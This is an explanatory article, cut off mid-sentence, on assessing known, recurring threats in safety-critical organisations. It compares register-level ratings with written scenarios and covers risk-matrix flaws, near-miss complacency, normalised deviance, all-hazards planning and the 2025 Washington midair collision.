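# Assessing known, recurring threats in safety-critical organisations: high-level and scenario-level risk assessment

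## What high-level and scenario-level risk assessments are

Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong in an organisation, estimating how likely and how serious each event would be, and presenting the results so that people can decide what to do. Hospitals, airports, power and water utilities and developers of advanced AI systems all do it. A high-level assessment gives a single judgement for a whole category, such as "cyber attack" or "mid-air collision". A scenario-level assessment separately rates and treats a specific sequence of events within such a category, from its source through named steps to a stated harm. Organisations need both, but the choice between them matters most for familiar threats, which can be assessed only as part of a broad category for years before anyone works out how they would unfold at a particular site.

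### The basic terms

A safety-critical organisation is one whose failures can kill or injure people, or cut off a service on which lives depend.

A hazard is a source of danger, while risk also includes the likelihood that the danger turns into harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of an ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowing boat but a small one to someone on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They express the relation loosely as risk = hazard / safeguards, so more safeguards make a risk smaller but never bring it to zero. They also count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole round the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

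Most organisations call a safeguard a control, meaning a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) uses "countermeasure" instead, because in a factory "control" already means control of the process.

Burnap (2021), in *Risk Management & Governance Knowledge Area*, defines a threat as an individual, event or action that can exploit a vulnerability, which is anything open to attack or misuse. The IEC definition is wider and includes any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation's operations or assets. The wider definition suits hospitals and airports better, since much of what goes wrong there involves no attacker. A known, recurring threat is one that has happened more than once, in the organisation or in similar ones, and has been documented. An example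 is ransomware in hospitals, where criminals encrypt a hospital's files and demand payment to restore them.

A risk register is an organisation's list of risks, usually with a rating and an owner for each. The rating often comes from a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood band and a severity band into one result. Organisations can choose the number of bands, and an annex to the IEC standard includes four sample grids, from three by three to five by five. Matrices also have faults.

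### Risk as a set of triplets

Engineers still teach the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick gave; TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a university textbook, uses it almost unchanged. A risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), in which s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

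R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" to mean a degree of belief based on the available evidence, and reserved "frequency" for what someone could count over repeated trials. An analyst can therefore give a probability to an event that has never happened at the site.

Suppose that a hospital's entry for "cyber attack" covers three scenarios, with these invented figures for one year:

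| Scenario | Probability | Days without the patient record | Probability × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware disables the computers on one ward | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| An attack on a software supplier stops the record system | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ransomware encrypts the record and its backups | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |

The last column makes the three scenarios look equal, and its sum is an average loss of 0.6 days a year. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence. They also found the average of the whole set insufficient, and wanted the curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of that much or more. If no more than one of the events happens in a year, the probability here is 0.51 for a loss of half a day or longer, 0.11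 for two days or longer and 0.01 for twenty days.

A high-level rating loses more of the set's detail than the average does. It replaces the three rows with one, in which s is "cyber attack", p is a band such as "possible" and x is a band such as "major", and nobody can recover the original rows from it. If better filtering stopped the ward malware altogether, the average loss would fall by a third and the rating might drop a band, but the twenty-day outage would be as likely as before.

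Assessors can also reduce a category to a single rating by choosing one scenario to represent it. *On human-centred security* (Beggs, Tucker and Wang, 2024) describes how assessors did this in the UK's National Security Strategy. They scored the plausible worst case of each risk for likelihood and impact, then plotted those cases on a matrix. This is more disciplined than a blended judgement because each point represents a specific scenario, but it leaves the other scenarios in the category unrated.

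The two levels differ in degree. Kaplan and Garrick admitted that the "scenarios" in their table were categories, since "pipe break" covers many kinds and sizes of break. In practice, a heading can be treated as a single scenario if one probability and one consequence fit everything under it. Breaks of slightly different sizes roughly meet this test, but "cyber attack" does not, because it covers outages from half a day to twenty days.

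They also dealt with the complaint that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They added an entry, N + 1, for every scenario the analysts had not thought of, and gave it its own probability. Analysts always have one piece of evidence about this entry, which is that nothing in it has happened yet, since they would otherwise have listed it elsewhere. By that reasoning, a known recurring threat always needs its own entry, because it has already happened.

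### One threat, written twice

Etges, Grenon and colleagues (2018), in *Development of an enterprise risk inventory for healthcare*, published a list of 28 risks for hospitals, which they drew from existing guidelines and from interviews with 15 risk officers in Brazil and the United States. The entry for cyber security describes a hacker, internal or external, who damages the hospital's information security or its ability to operate, and adds that ransomware is often involved. It marks all five kinds of impact in the inventory: on patients, finances, reputation, legal position and society. A hospital might turn this into a register line as follows:

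> Cyber attack, including ransomware. Likelihood: possible. Severity: major. Rating: high. Owner: chief information officer. Controls: firewall, antivirus software, backups, staff training.

The same threat, written as a scenario for an imaginary hospital, takes a paragraph:

> A criminal group buys the remote-access password of the firm that services the hospital's scanners. It logs in on a Saturday night, when nobody watches the access logs, using only the password because the account doesn't require a second proof of identity. It then moves from the scanner network to the servers that hold the patient record, because no firewall separates the two. It deletes the backups, which are on the same network, and encrypts the record and the laboratory system. The emergency department works on paper for twenty days, without allergy lists, current prescriptions or earlier test results. A patient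 dies after receiving a drug that staff would have ruled out if they had been able to see the record.

The second version gives its reader several things that are missing from the first:

- The source and the way in. An angry employee would fit the register line just as well as a gang that enters through a supplier.
- The order of the steps, and so the places where a control could break the sequence: the login, the weekend watch on the logs, the boundary between the networks, the location of the backups.
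- The condition of each control. "Backups" appears in the register line as a protection, but these backups fail, because the attackers can reach them.
- A stated harm to a patient, and how long the danger lasts. "Major" could as easily mean a fine.
- The people who have to act. The chief information officer owns the line but does not run the emergency department's paper procedure or manage the contract for the scanners.
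- An event definite enough to estimate and to test. Staff can check this week whether the scanner account reaches the record servers. They cannot check "cyber attack".

According to Beggs and colleagues, one purpose of a security scenario is to give someone enough information to simulate the threat.

Readers also interpret broad lines differently. The risk officers Etges and colleagues interviewed complained that they had no common definitions. "Fraud" covers both taking money from Medicare, the US public insurance programme, and photographing a medical record, so two managers who both rate it as high may have different events in mind. The researchers therefore added a fuller description and a scenario to each line of the inventory.

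### What a high-level assessment is for

A board that has to divide a budget between cyber security, staffing and fire protection needs entries of similar breadth on a common scale, not several hundred attack sequences. Hospitals that share an inventory of such risks can also compare themselves with each other. Etges and colleagues surveyed healthcare risk managers between October 2017 and January 2018, and cyber attack ranked first, ahead of sentinel events, the hospital term for unexpected events that kill or seriously harm a patient. Respondents rated only how far they agreed that each risk was important, so the ranking reflects professional opinion. It could help a board decide how much attention cyber security deserves, but not whether to spend the money on separating networks or moving the backups.

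Burnap links the two levels to different people. Senior managers care most about risks to the goals of the whole system, while operational staff care about the component they need for their own work. A component far down the supply chain, such as the maintenance firm's password in the hospital scenario, may look unimportant to senior managers and still be an employee's biggest risk.

Detail can also make an assessment harder to carry out. *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, an article by an engineer for the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, describes assessments in which plant owners received lists of more than 300 possible routes of attack. The lists took far longer to work through and overwhelmed the plant staff, who knew the equipment but not the terminology, without making the analysis more complete. The engineer advises starting from six broad areas, such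 as social engineering and the supply chain, and going into detail only where the threat requires it. A high-level assessment does the same for a whole organisation by showing where scenarios are worth writing.

### Two levels in the standards

The IEC standard covers the systems that run industrial plants, and it requires both levels. The organisation carries out an initial risk assessment, then divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with common security requirements, and compares the initial risk with the risk it is willing to tolerate. The detailed assessment then has thirteen steps. Assessors identify threats and vulnerabilities, estimate consequences and likelihood as if no controls existed, look at the existing controls, estimate again, and add controls if the remaining risk is too high. IEC lists edition 1.0, dated 24 June 2020, as current, and the responsible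 committee intends to leave the text unchanged until 2027.

According to ISAGCA, the initial assessment, formerly called "high-level", is quick because assessors set the likelihood of an attack to one and ask only how bad the worst case would be. They consider likelihood at the detailed stage, for the areas with the worst results, but specialists disagree about how to treat it even there. Some keep it at one because records of past incidents are too poor to support an estimate. Others estimate it conservatively from the skill and access an attack would need.

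The corresponding guidance for information security in organisations of every kind is ISO/IEC 27005. Its current, fourth edition is ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, published in October 2022. According to *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), this edition introduced risk scenarios and contrasted two ways of finding risks. The event-based approach starts from sources of risk and the parties that they use or affect, and leads to strategic scenarios. PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 main changes and implications* describes this approach as a high-level assessment. The asset-based approach starts from particular assets, threats and vulnerabilities, and leads to operational scenarios. Drata, a software vendor, notes that the standard presents the two approaches as complementary.

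Asset-based and scenario-based assessment differ in where the analyst starts, but their entries contain the same kind of information. The British standard BS 7799-3, quoted in O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, treats the two as fundamentally identical because both describe a threat that exploits a vulnerability and has a consequence. A triplet could hold an entry from either. Neither approach guarantees a specific result, and an assessor who works through assets one by one can still write "server: cyber attack: high".

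*EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024), the method published by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, makes the link between the levels most explicit. ANSSI states that the current edition, version 1.5, conforms to ISO/IEC 27005:2022. The method has five workshops. The third builds strategic scenarios, which are the paths an attacker could take through an organisation and its partners to reach a goal, and rates their severity. The fourth works out the technical steps of each path as an operational scenario and rates its likelihood. The method assigns a risk level only to the two scenarios combined. In ANSSI's running example, a competitor who wants a fictitious vaccine maker's research could attack the company directly, through a partner laboratory or through the IT contractor. All three paths have the same severity, "serious", but each has its own likelihood rating.

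Severity therefore comes from the upper level and likelihood from the lower one, much as in the industrial method. If a risk register assigns a likelihood directly to "cyber attack", the figure lacks the lower-level analysis needed to support it. ANSSI does allow preliminary studies to use the relevance of an attacker and goal in place of likelihood.

ANSSI suggests three to six pairs of attacker and goal and one to three paths for each, which keeps the workload modest, as an ordinary study produces three to eighteen operational scenarios. For the security accreditation of a system, organisations commonly redo the whole study every three years and review the operational scenarios every year in light of incidents, new vulnerabilities and new attack methods.

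In a two-level method, people still have to decide which threats to assess at the lower level. EBIOS covers common risks, including accidents, with a baseline of standard measures, and uses scenarios only for deliberate attacks, especially targeted ones. In the vaccine example, the working group considered a criminal who threatens to tamper with vaccines for ransom. The group noted that ransomware attacks were rising but that few had been confirmed on industrial systems, and it left the threat out of the first round of scenarios.

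## Why a known threat can go unmanaged under a high-level rating

ANSSI's fictional vaccine maker left ransomware out of its first round of scenarios. An organisation that omits a known threat in this way usually still has it on its risk register, within a broader entry that has a rating, an owner and a few controls. That entry may describe the category fairly but still lead the organisation to direct money and attention to the wrong part of it. This happens partly because of arithmetic and partly because of how people treat a danger they have lived with for years.

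### One line, six threats

Suppose that one register line covers six separate threats, with these invented figures. Five of them each have a probability of 0.3 in any year and cost 1 unit when they happen. The sixth has a probability of 0.1 and costs 100. Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results gives the expected loss for a year:

5 × (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 100) = 1.5 + 10 = 11.5

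The sixth threat accounts for 10 of the 11.5 units, or 87%, but causes only 0.1 of the 1.6 events the whole line produces in an average year, or one in sixteen. Dividing 11.5 by 1.6 gives an average loss of about 7 per event, although no event causes a loss of that size. A manager who prepares for a loss of 7 does more than five of the threats require and very little about the sixth.

If the organisation can afford to halve the probability of either the five small threats or the large one, the two options look like this:

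| | Events a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.60 | 11.50 |
| Halve the five small threats | 0.85 | 10.75 |
| Halve the large threat | 1.55 | 6.50 |

Halving the small threats cuts the number of incidents by almost half and the expected loss by 6.5%. Halving the large one cuts the expected loss by 43% but the number of incidents by only 3%, so a department that measures its success by incidents prevented would have little improvement to report.

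Local experience gives the same impression. Over five years, the site can expect seven or eight small events and has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding the large one. If it does avoid it, staff who worked there throughout would have good reason to call the whole category a nuisance.

An assessor who has to give the line one rating can underestimate or overestimate the risk. Thinking of the usual event leads to "likely, minor", which hides the sixth threat. Thinking of the worst event leads to "catastrophic". If the assessor combines that with the chance that any of the six happens, which is 85% if they are independent, the expected loss comes out at 85, more than seven times the true figure. Even this overestimate may leave the sixth threat unmanaged, because the owner of a highly rated line can respond with cheap measures against the five small threats and report that work is under way.

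### What a risk matrix does to the figures

Splitting the line into six, one for each threat, would solve the averaging problem, but most organisations would then rate the threats on a risk matrix. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

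One reason is range compression, where risks of very different sizes receive the same rating. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of an oil-industry conference paper, gives a loss scale on which the top band starts at $20 million. A loss of $21 million and a loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo well blowout cost BP, both score 6. If the two are equally likely, they fall in the same cell of the risk matrix, although the expected loss from the second is more than 2,000 times larger.

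Matrices can also put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's four-point scales the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane scores 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, which multiply to 4. Yet the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car leaks 26. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which is a slip, but the matrix has the order wrong on either figure.)

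A matrix can also overrate the rarer, more severe event, as in an example of Cox's that Krisper retells. A one-ounce fuel spill five times an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, while a ten-pound spill once a week adds up to ten. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both arguably fall in the highest frequency band, so severity alone decides the rating and the ten-pound spill is rated higher despite its smaller weekly total. An assessor therefore can't repair a matrix by always moving rare, severe risks up a band.

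Cox's most serious result concerns risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the common ones are mild and the rare ones severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern in many, perhaps most, of the places where people use matrices, since organisations have already worked to make their worst events rare. They restate Cox's proof for a matrix of four cells. Give frequency and severity each a scale from 0 to 1, and divide both scales at 0.5. A risk is low if both values fall in the lower half, high if both fall in the upper half, and medium otherwise. Now let frequency and severity always add up to, say, 0.75:

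- A risk with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 rates as low, and its product is 0.14.
- A risk with frequency 0.6 and severity 0.15 rates as medium, and its product is 0.09.

The matrix ranks every other such pair wrongly too, because the risks rated low all have products between 0.125 and 0.141 and those rated medium all have products below 0.125. Using the matrix to compare a low risk with a medium one is therefore less accurate than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

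More careful design removes some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the theory, sets out three conditions that Cox thought a sensible matrix should meet. Every risk in a red cell should exceed every risk in a green one, a small change in the inputs should not turn green straight into red, and equal risks should get equal colours, at least at the two extremes. Three-by-three and four-by-four matrices each have only one colouring in red, yellow and green that meets all three conditions. In both, every cell in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest severity column is green.

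On a matrix with equal bands and a severity scale that runs to 100, all six invented threats are green, because the five small ones fall in the lowest severity column and the large one falls in the lowest likelihood row. A matrix that strictly follows Cox's rules would therefore give the same colour to expected losses of 0.3 and 10.

It is less clear how often matrices misrank real risks. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that a blood transfusion can pass on, using Canadian frequency estimates from 1987 to 1996 and severity categories from the UK's National Health Service. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix showed range compression, since its "low" category held risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But it did not misrank the infections, because the medium risks were larger than the low ones. Misranking appeared only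 after the researchers added four artificial data points, based on a curve fitted to the real ones.

The data on HIV and hepatitis G also illustrate Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence. HIV has very high severity and a frequency of one in a million, while hepatitis G has very low severity and a frequency of one in a hundred. The product is 0.1 for both, but no blood service would treat them alike.

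Specialists disagree about whether to keep using risk matrices. Krisper would replace them with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The paper that JPT summarises reviewed 30 oil-industry papers that used matrices, found inconsistent cell colouring in most of them, and found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices to start discussion among staff, provided that the colour doesn't determine the decision. This seems reasonable for comparing broad categories or showing a board its main risks on one page. It doesn't work for deciding which of six threats within a category to spend money on, because Cox lists allocating resources to countermeasures among the things a matrix cannot support.

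### Controls that belong to no particular threat

Someone in the organisation usually knows about the sixth threat, even if the matrix doesn't show it. That knowledge has no effect if the register lists controls only for the category as a whole. In the previous section, the hospital's line for cyber attack listed a firewall, antivirus software, backups and staff training. All four help against ordinary malware on a ward computer, but the list doesn't show that they do much less against the gang with the maintenance firm's password. The firewall admits a valid login, and the hospital's training doesn't reach the supplier's staff.

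Practitioners often describe controls by quantity. For *How Long is a Piece of String*, Green, Prince and colleagues interviewed ten people who assess cyber risk to industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities. One way of presenting improvements to managers was a roadmap whose bronze, silver and gold levels stood for four, seven and ten controls. A plant could reach gold even if none of its ten controls hindered the attack most likely to shut it down.

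*Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (Oltramari and Kott, 2018) describes the same habit in automated monitoring. Risk scores for a computer network are often simple sums or counts, for instance of missing software updates, but where the weaknesses are on the network may matter far more than the total. A hospital would greatly improve its score by updating 500 ward computers, even if it did nothing about the scanner account.

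Oltramari and Kott found that the cybersecurity practitioners they studied described risk in terms of the contest with an adversary and did not think in terms of likelihood and impact. The people Green and colleagues interviewed, however, often used a client's matrix of likelihood against consequence. The difference may come from their jobs, because an assessor has to report to managers and a defender doesn't. If so, the staff who run the controls and the staff who fill in the risk register describe the same threat in different terms, and those who run the controls can't act on an entry such as "likelihood: possible, severity: major".

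### A threat without an owner

Each line in a risk register normally has an owner, who is responsible for a whole category of risk. But the steps of a particular attack or accident may cross several departments, as they do in the hospital scenario, with no department responsible for more than its own part.

The interviews by Green and colleagues show how hard it can be to bring such knowledge together. The assessors most often named understanding the system as both the most difficult and the most important phase of their work. Network diagrams were out of date or wrong. Outside contractors had built many of the systems and kept the knowledge of how those systems worked. An assessor might collect nine of the ten pieces of information needed to understand a system and never find the person who had the tenth. Some plant staff were hostile because they thought the assessor had come to catch them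 out.

At the end of an assessment, the assessors looked for a service owner and a risk owner to discuss the results with. Some reported only "low", "medium" or "high" because they thought more detail would complicate the results without helping the client. This is sensible with a busy manager, but the person who accepts the risk may then know less about it than anyone else who took part. Ten telephone interviews can't establish how common this is, though the interviewees were professional assessors.

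### Near misses as proof of safety

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but, by luck, did not. An organisation with a recurring threat tends to have many near misses, which ought to be its best source of information about that threat. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people use them.

In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors judged a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and the rating after a failure differed significantly from both. Luck separated the near miss from the failure, so participants gave the manager credit for being lucky.

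The second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on past failures and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They also felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The likelihood band in a risk register could therefore stay at "possible" for years while staff who know of the near misses take more chances.

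Feeling safer after harmless failures is a mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a control fails four times in a year and that each failure has a one in five chance of killing someone. The chance that nobody dies is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. Four harmless failures are therefore quite likely even when the danger is severe, with 0.8 deaths expected that year. Close encounters can accumulate in a database in this way without changing anyone's assessment, as they did before the collision over Washington in January 2025.

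The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action, using hazards that include a hurricane and a storm that threatened an oil rig. People underestimate the danger when they see the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the paper's abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2015) reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

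Managers seem to have some influence on whether an organisation recognises its near misses. Researchers examined in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, Design World reported. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, they concluded that NASA recognised near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the significance of the project. Nobody assigned leaders to missions at random, so other differences between the periods could explain part of the result. But the result comes from real missions, unlike those of the experiments.

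A near miss is easier to misread when the risk is recorded only as a high-level entry such as "cyber attack". If an attacker logs in with a stolen password but leaves before reaching the patient record, the person responsible for that entry can record another year without a major incident. Someone with the written scenario would see that the first three steps of the attack had succeeded.

### Deviations that become normal

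Dillon and Tinsley's participants reacted to one near miss or a few. Over a longer period, an organisation may change what it counts as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up after take-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a pair of rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Under the design, the seals should not have been damaged at all. Engineers found damage on earlier flights, analysed it, decided that it was within a safety margin and approved the next launch. They took each safe return as support for that decision, and a fault that would once have stopped a launch became an expected, documented condition. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule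 for this to happen. Staff followed the procedures for accepting a risk, and each time they accepted a little more damage.

Allan McDonald, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, had not accepted the risk. He refused to sign the launch approval, and his boss signed it instead. Vice's *how mistakes were made* quotes the official inquiry, which reported that McDonald was told the matter was not his concern and his objections would be passed on as advice. The threat was documented and McDonald argued about it the night before, but he could not stop the launch.

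Vice also reports a competing explanation, that the people who knew of the danger did not communicate it clearly enough, so managers understood the figures but not what they meant for the crew. If poor communication was the cause, a more vivid description of the accident might have been enough. If Vaughan is right, managers would have grown used to the better description, as they had to the earlier warnings, and only a limit set before the first damaged seal came back could have worked. Her explanation fits the history better, since the seals had been reviewed repeatedly. A written scenario is therefore weak protection against the mechanism Vaughan describes unless it also states how much deviation the organisation will tolerate.

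### When the document replaces the work

An assessment can also become a reason to stop working on a threat. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke describes "fantasy documents", which are plans for disasters that an organisation has little experience of and no realistic way to control. His examples include plans to clean up huge oil spills and to evacuate the area around a nuclear power station. He argues that such plans serve mainly to persuade regulators, the public and the organisation itself that the danger is under control.

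The idea only partly fits a known, recurring threat. The planners Clarke studied had almost no experience to draw on, but a hospital planning for ransomware can read about what happened when it hit other hospitals, so it has less excuse for an unrealistic plan.

*Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes between what people do in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings and risk assessments, and whether the job itself hurts anyone. It calls the first "safety work" and the second "the safety of work". Organisations can do a lot of safety work without affecting the safety of work, partly because safety work also serves to satisfy regulators and show commitment. An annual review of an entry in the risk register is safety work, and it improves the safety of work only if someone changes a control as a result.

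The assessors interviewed by Green and colleagues had seen this happen. Their most common criticism of published standards was that compliance did not make a site more secure. Some thought the spreadsheets they filled in turned assessment into box-ticking, and one remarked that the Titanic had surely complied with every flotation standard when it left Belfast. Others found compliance lists useful as reminders of areas they might otherwise forget. Both views are compatible with Rae and Provan's distinction, because an assessor can use a checklist to find useful questions or complete it without asking any.

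### The case for general assessment

Emergency planners have a strong argument for the all-hazards approach, in which an organisation prepares for the tasks that many emergencies have in common instead of writing a separate plan for every threat. A hospital that receives a hundred casualties has to clear beds, call in staff and decide whom to treat first, whether the cause was a bomb, a chemical leak or an epidemic. Drills take money and staff time, so a hospital can hold only a few, and it gets more from each one if the lessons apply to several emergencies. Unlike any scenario-level assessment, general preparation also helps with scenarios nobody has thought of, for which Kaplan and Garrick added an entry to their list.

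The six invented threats show why a shared control is attractive. One that cut the loss from every threat by a fifth would remove 2.3 units of expected loss, three times as much as halving the loss from the five small threats. Halving the loss from the large threat would remove 5 units, but the shared control might be cheaper and would also work against a seventh threat that nobody had listed.

Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, looked for evidence for this approach in 24 general hospitals in Israel, where it was already national policy. Sixteen experts used 490 measurable items to score each hospital's readiness for mass casualties, a toxic release and a biological event such as a pandemic. Of these items, 239 applied to all three emergencies and 251 to only one. The experts reviewed the written procedures,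 then visited the hospitals to check everything else.

Hospitals that were ready for one emergency tended to be ready for the others. The rank correlations between the three overall scores were moderate, from 0.46 to 0.55. Squared, they show that one ranking accounts for between 21% and 30% of the variation in another. A good score for mass casualties is therefore some evidence that a hospital is ready for a toxic release, but it leaves most of the differences between hospitals unexplained.

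The researchers then correlated each component with overall readiness for each emergency. A dash means that they found no statistically significant relationship.

| Component | Mass casualties | Toxic release | Biological event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and drills for mass casualties | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Training and drills for a toxic release | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Training and drills for a biological event | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
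| Staff knowledge of mass casualties | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Staff knowledge of a toxic release | – | – | – |
| Staff knowledge of a biological event | 0.44 | – | – |
| Written procedures for mass casualties | – | 0.58 | – |
| Written procedures for a toxic release | – | 0.67 | – |
| Written procedures for a biological event | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Equipment for mass casualties | – | – | – |
| Equipment for a toxic release | – | 0.75 | – |
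| Equipment for a biological event | 0.51 | – | 0.59 |

Training and drills are the clearest example of a shared control, because every kind of drill was associated with better readiness for every emergency. Knowledge of how to handle mass casualties and written procedures for a biological event were also shared controls. Equipment for a toxic release, including protective masks and decontamination sites, was associated only with readiness for a toxic release, as were the procedures for one.

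Hospitals with better written procedures for mass casualties were not measurably better prepared for them, which bears on Clarke's argument about documents. Adini and colleagues suggest that experienced staff rely less on documents in familiar emergencies, and that procedures matter more in rare ones. This is plausible in Israel, where hospitals had dealt with many mass-casualty events.

The study has several limitations. Each component counts towards the overall score for its own emergency, which partly explains the high correlations between drills and their matching emergencies. With 36 correlations and only 24 hospitals, one or two could reach significance by chance. The researchers note that the associations may not be causal, since a strong management team could improve readiness for everything. They measured readiness by inspection, not by performance in real emergencies.

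Adini and colleagues conclude that health authorities should discourage separate plans for each type of emergency. Their evidence supports sharing drills and basic training, but it gives much weaker support for assessing all emergencies together. More than half of the items on their list applied to only one emergency, so an inspector who asked only about general readiness would have had no reason to check specific items, such as the number of masks. Israeli policy also told hospitals to adapt the parts specific to each emergency, such as isolation rooms and decontamination.

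The study also covered only what a hospital does once an emergency has begun. Such drills limit harm, and they may well help an emergency department that has to work on paper for twenty days, but they don't remove a supplier's password or move the backups to another network. The all-hazards argument is strongest for controls that deal with consequences, which many threats share, and weakest for controls that prevent a particular threat from causing them.

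## Finding the known threats that an existing assessment leaves unmanaged

An organisation can find the known threats that its shared controls would not prevent without repeating its whole risk assessment. Assessors list past incidents and near misses, ask five questions about each, and then decide which deserve a written scenario. Most of the evidence is already in the organisation's records or known to its staff.

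### Listing the threats

Assessors should start the list from events and warnings. If they start from the headings in the risk register, they will only reproduce the broad categories under which the threats went unnoticed.

Assessors should start with the organisation's own incidents and near misses, using measurements as well as the reports people chose to file. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots had filed about 18 reports a year of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport through one reporting scheme. Radar data showed helicopters on two local routes coming within 500 feet of airplanes 5.6 times a month,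 or about 67 times a year. Some pilots may not have known how close they came, and others had the second aircraft in sight and saw nothing to report. In the year before the collision, pilots in the Army brigade that flew the helicopter filed no hazard reports on any subject, which an assessor would have been wrong to take as a sign of safety.

The next source is the near misses and disasters of similar organisations. According to Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds*, Homendy told reporters that airlines had called her to say the next midair collision would be in Burbank. Any airport where helicopters pass under an approach path should have the Washington collision on its list.

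Assessors should also collect warnings from staff, consultants and auditors, including proposals that managers turned down. Rejected proposals are especially useful because they usually describe the danger and suggest a control. Some people will not speak freely while they still work for the organisation. NTSB investigators met current and former air traffic staff who spoke only because they had retired or were about to, and one safety specialist waited until her retirement was final. Assessors should therefore interview people who have recently left, and interview current staff without their managers present.

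### Five questions about each threat

| Question | What counts as an answer | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a written scenario? | A sequence from a source to a stated harm, at a named place | A category heading |
| Is there a specific control? | A measure that would break a named step in that sequence | A measure listed against the whole category, such as "staff training" |
| When did someone last test that control? | The date and result of a trial under the conditions in the scenario | A review of the paperwork, or a year without an accident |
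| Who owns the threat? | One named person with the authority and money to change the control | A committee with no budget, or several departments that each own a step |
| What would reopen the assessment? | A count or event, fixed in advance, that obliges the owner to reassess | The next annual review |

The scenario comes first because the assessor must know which step of it a control is meant to stop before judging whether the control is specific. The assessor should ask to see the document, the test result and the name, and should put the questions to both the people who operate the control and the owner of the register entry. If their answers differ, it is safer to record a "no".

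The reopening trigger is the item organisations are most likely to lack, and they have to set it before the events that would count towards it. People tend to read a near miss as evidence that they are safe, so a team that sets the limit after ten near misses will probably set it above ten. For the supplier's account in the imaginary hospital, the trigger might be a single login outside the agreed maintenance hours.

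A threat can fail all five questions and still need little attention, for example if the worst it can do is close a car park. The answers identify gaps in how a threat is managed, but the assessor still has to consider how much harm could follow.

### The Washington collision

The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published low-level helicopter route, and the airliner was about to land on runway 33. The route let helicopters fly directly beneath an approach path that airliners used, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). A helicopter that kept to the 200-foot limit and followed the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the correct approach to runway 33, and the gap would shrink if the helicopter strayed west or the airliner came in low. The two aircraft collided at about 278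 feet.

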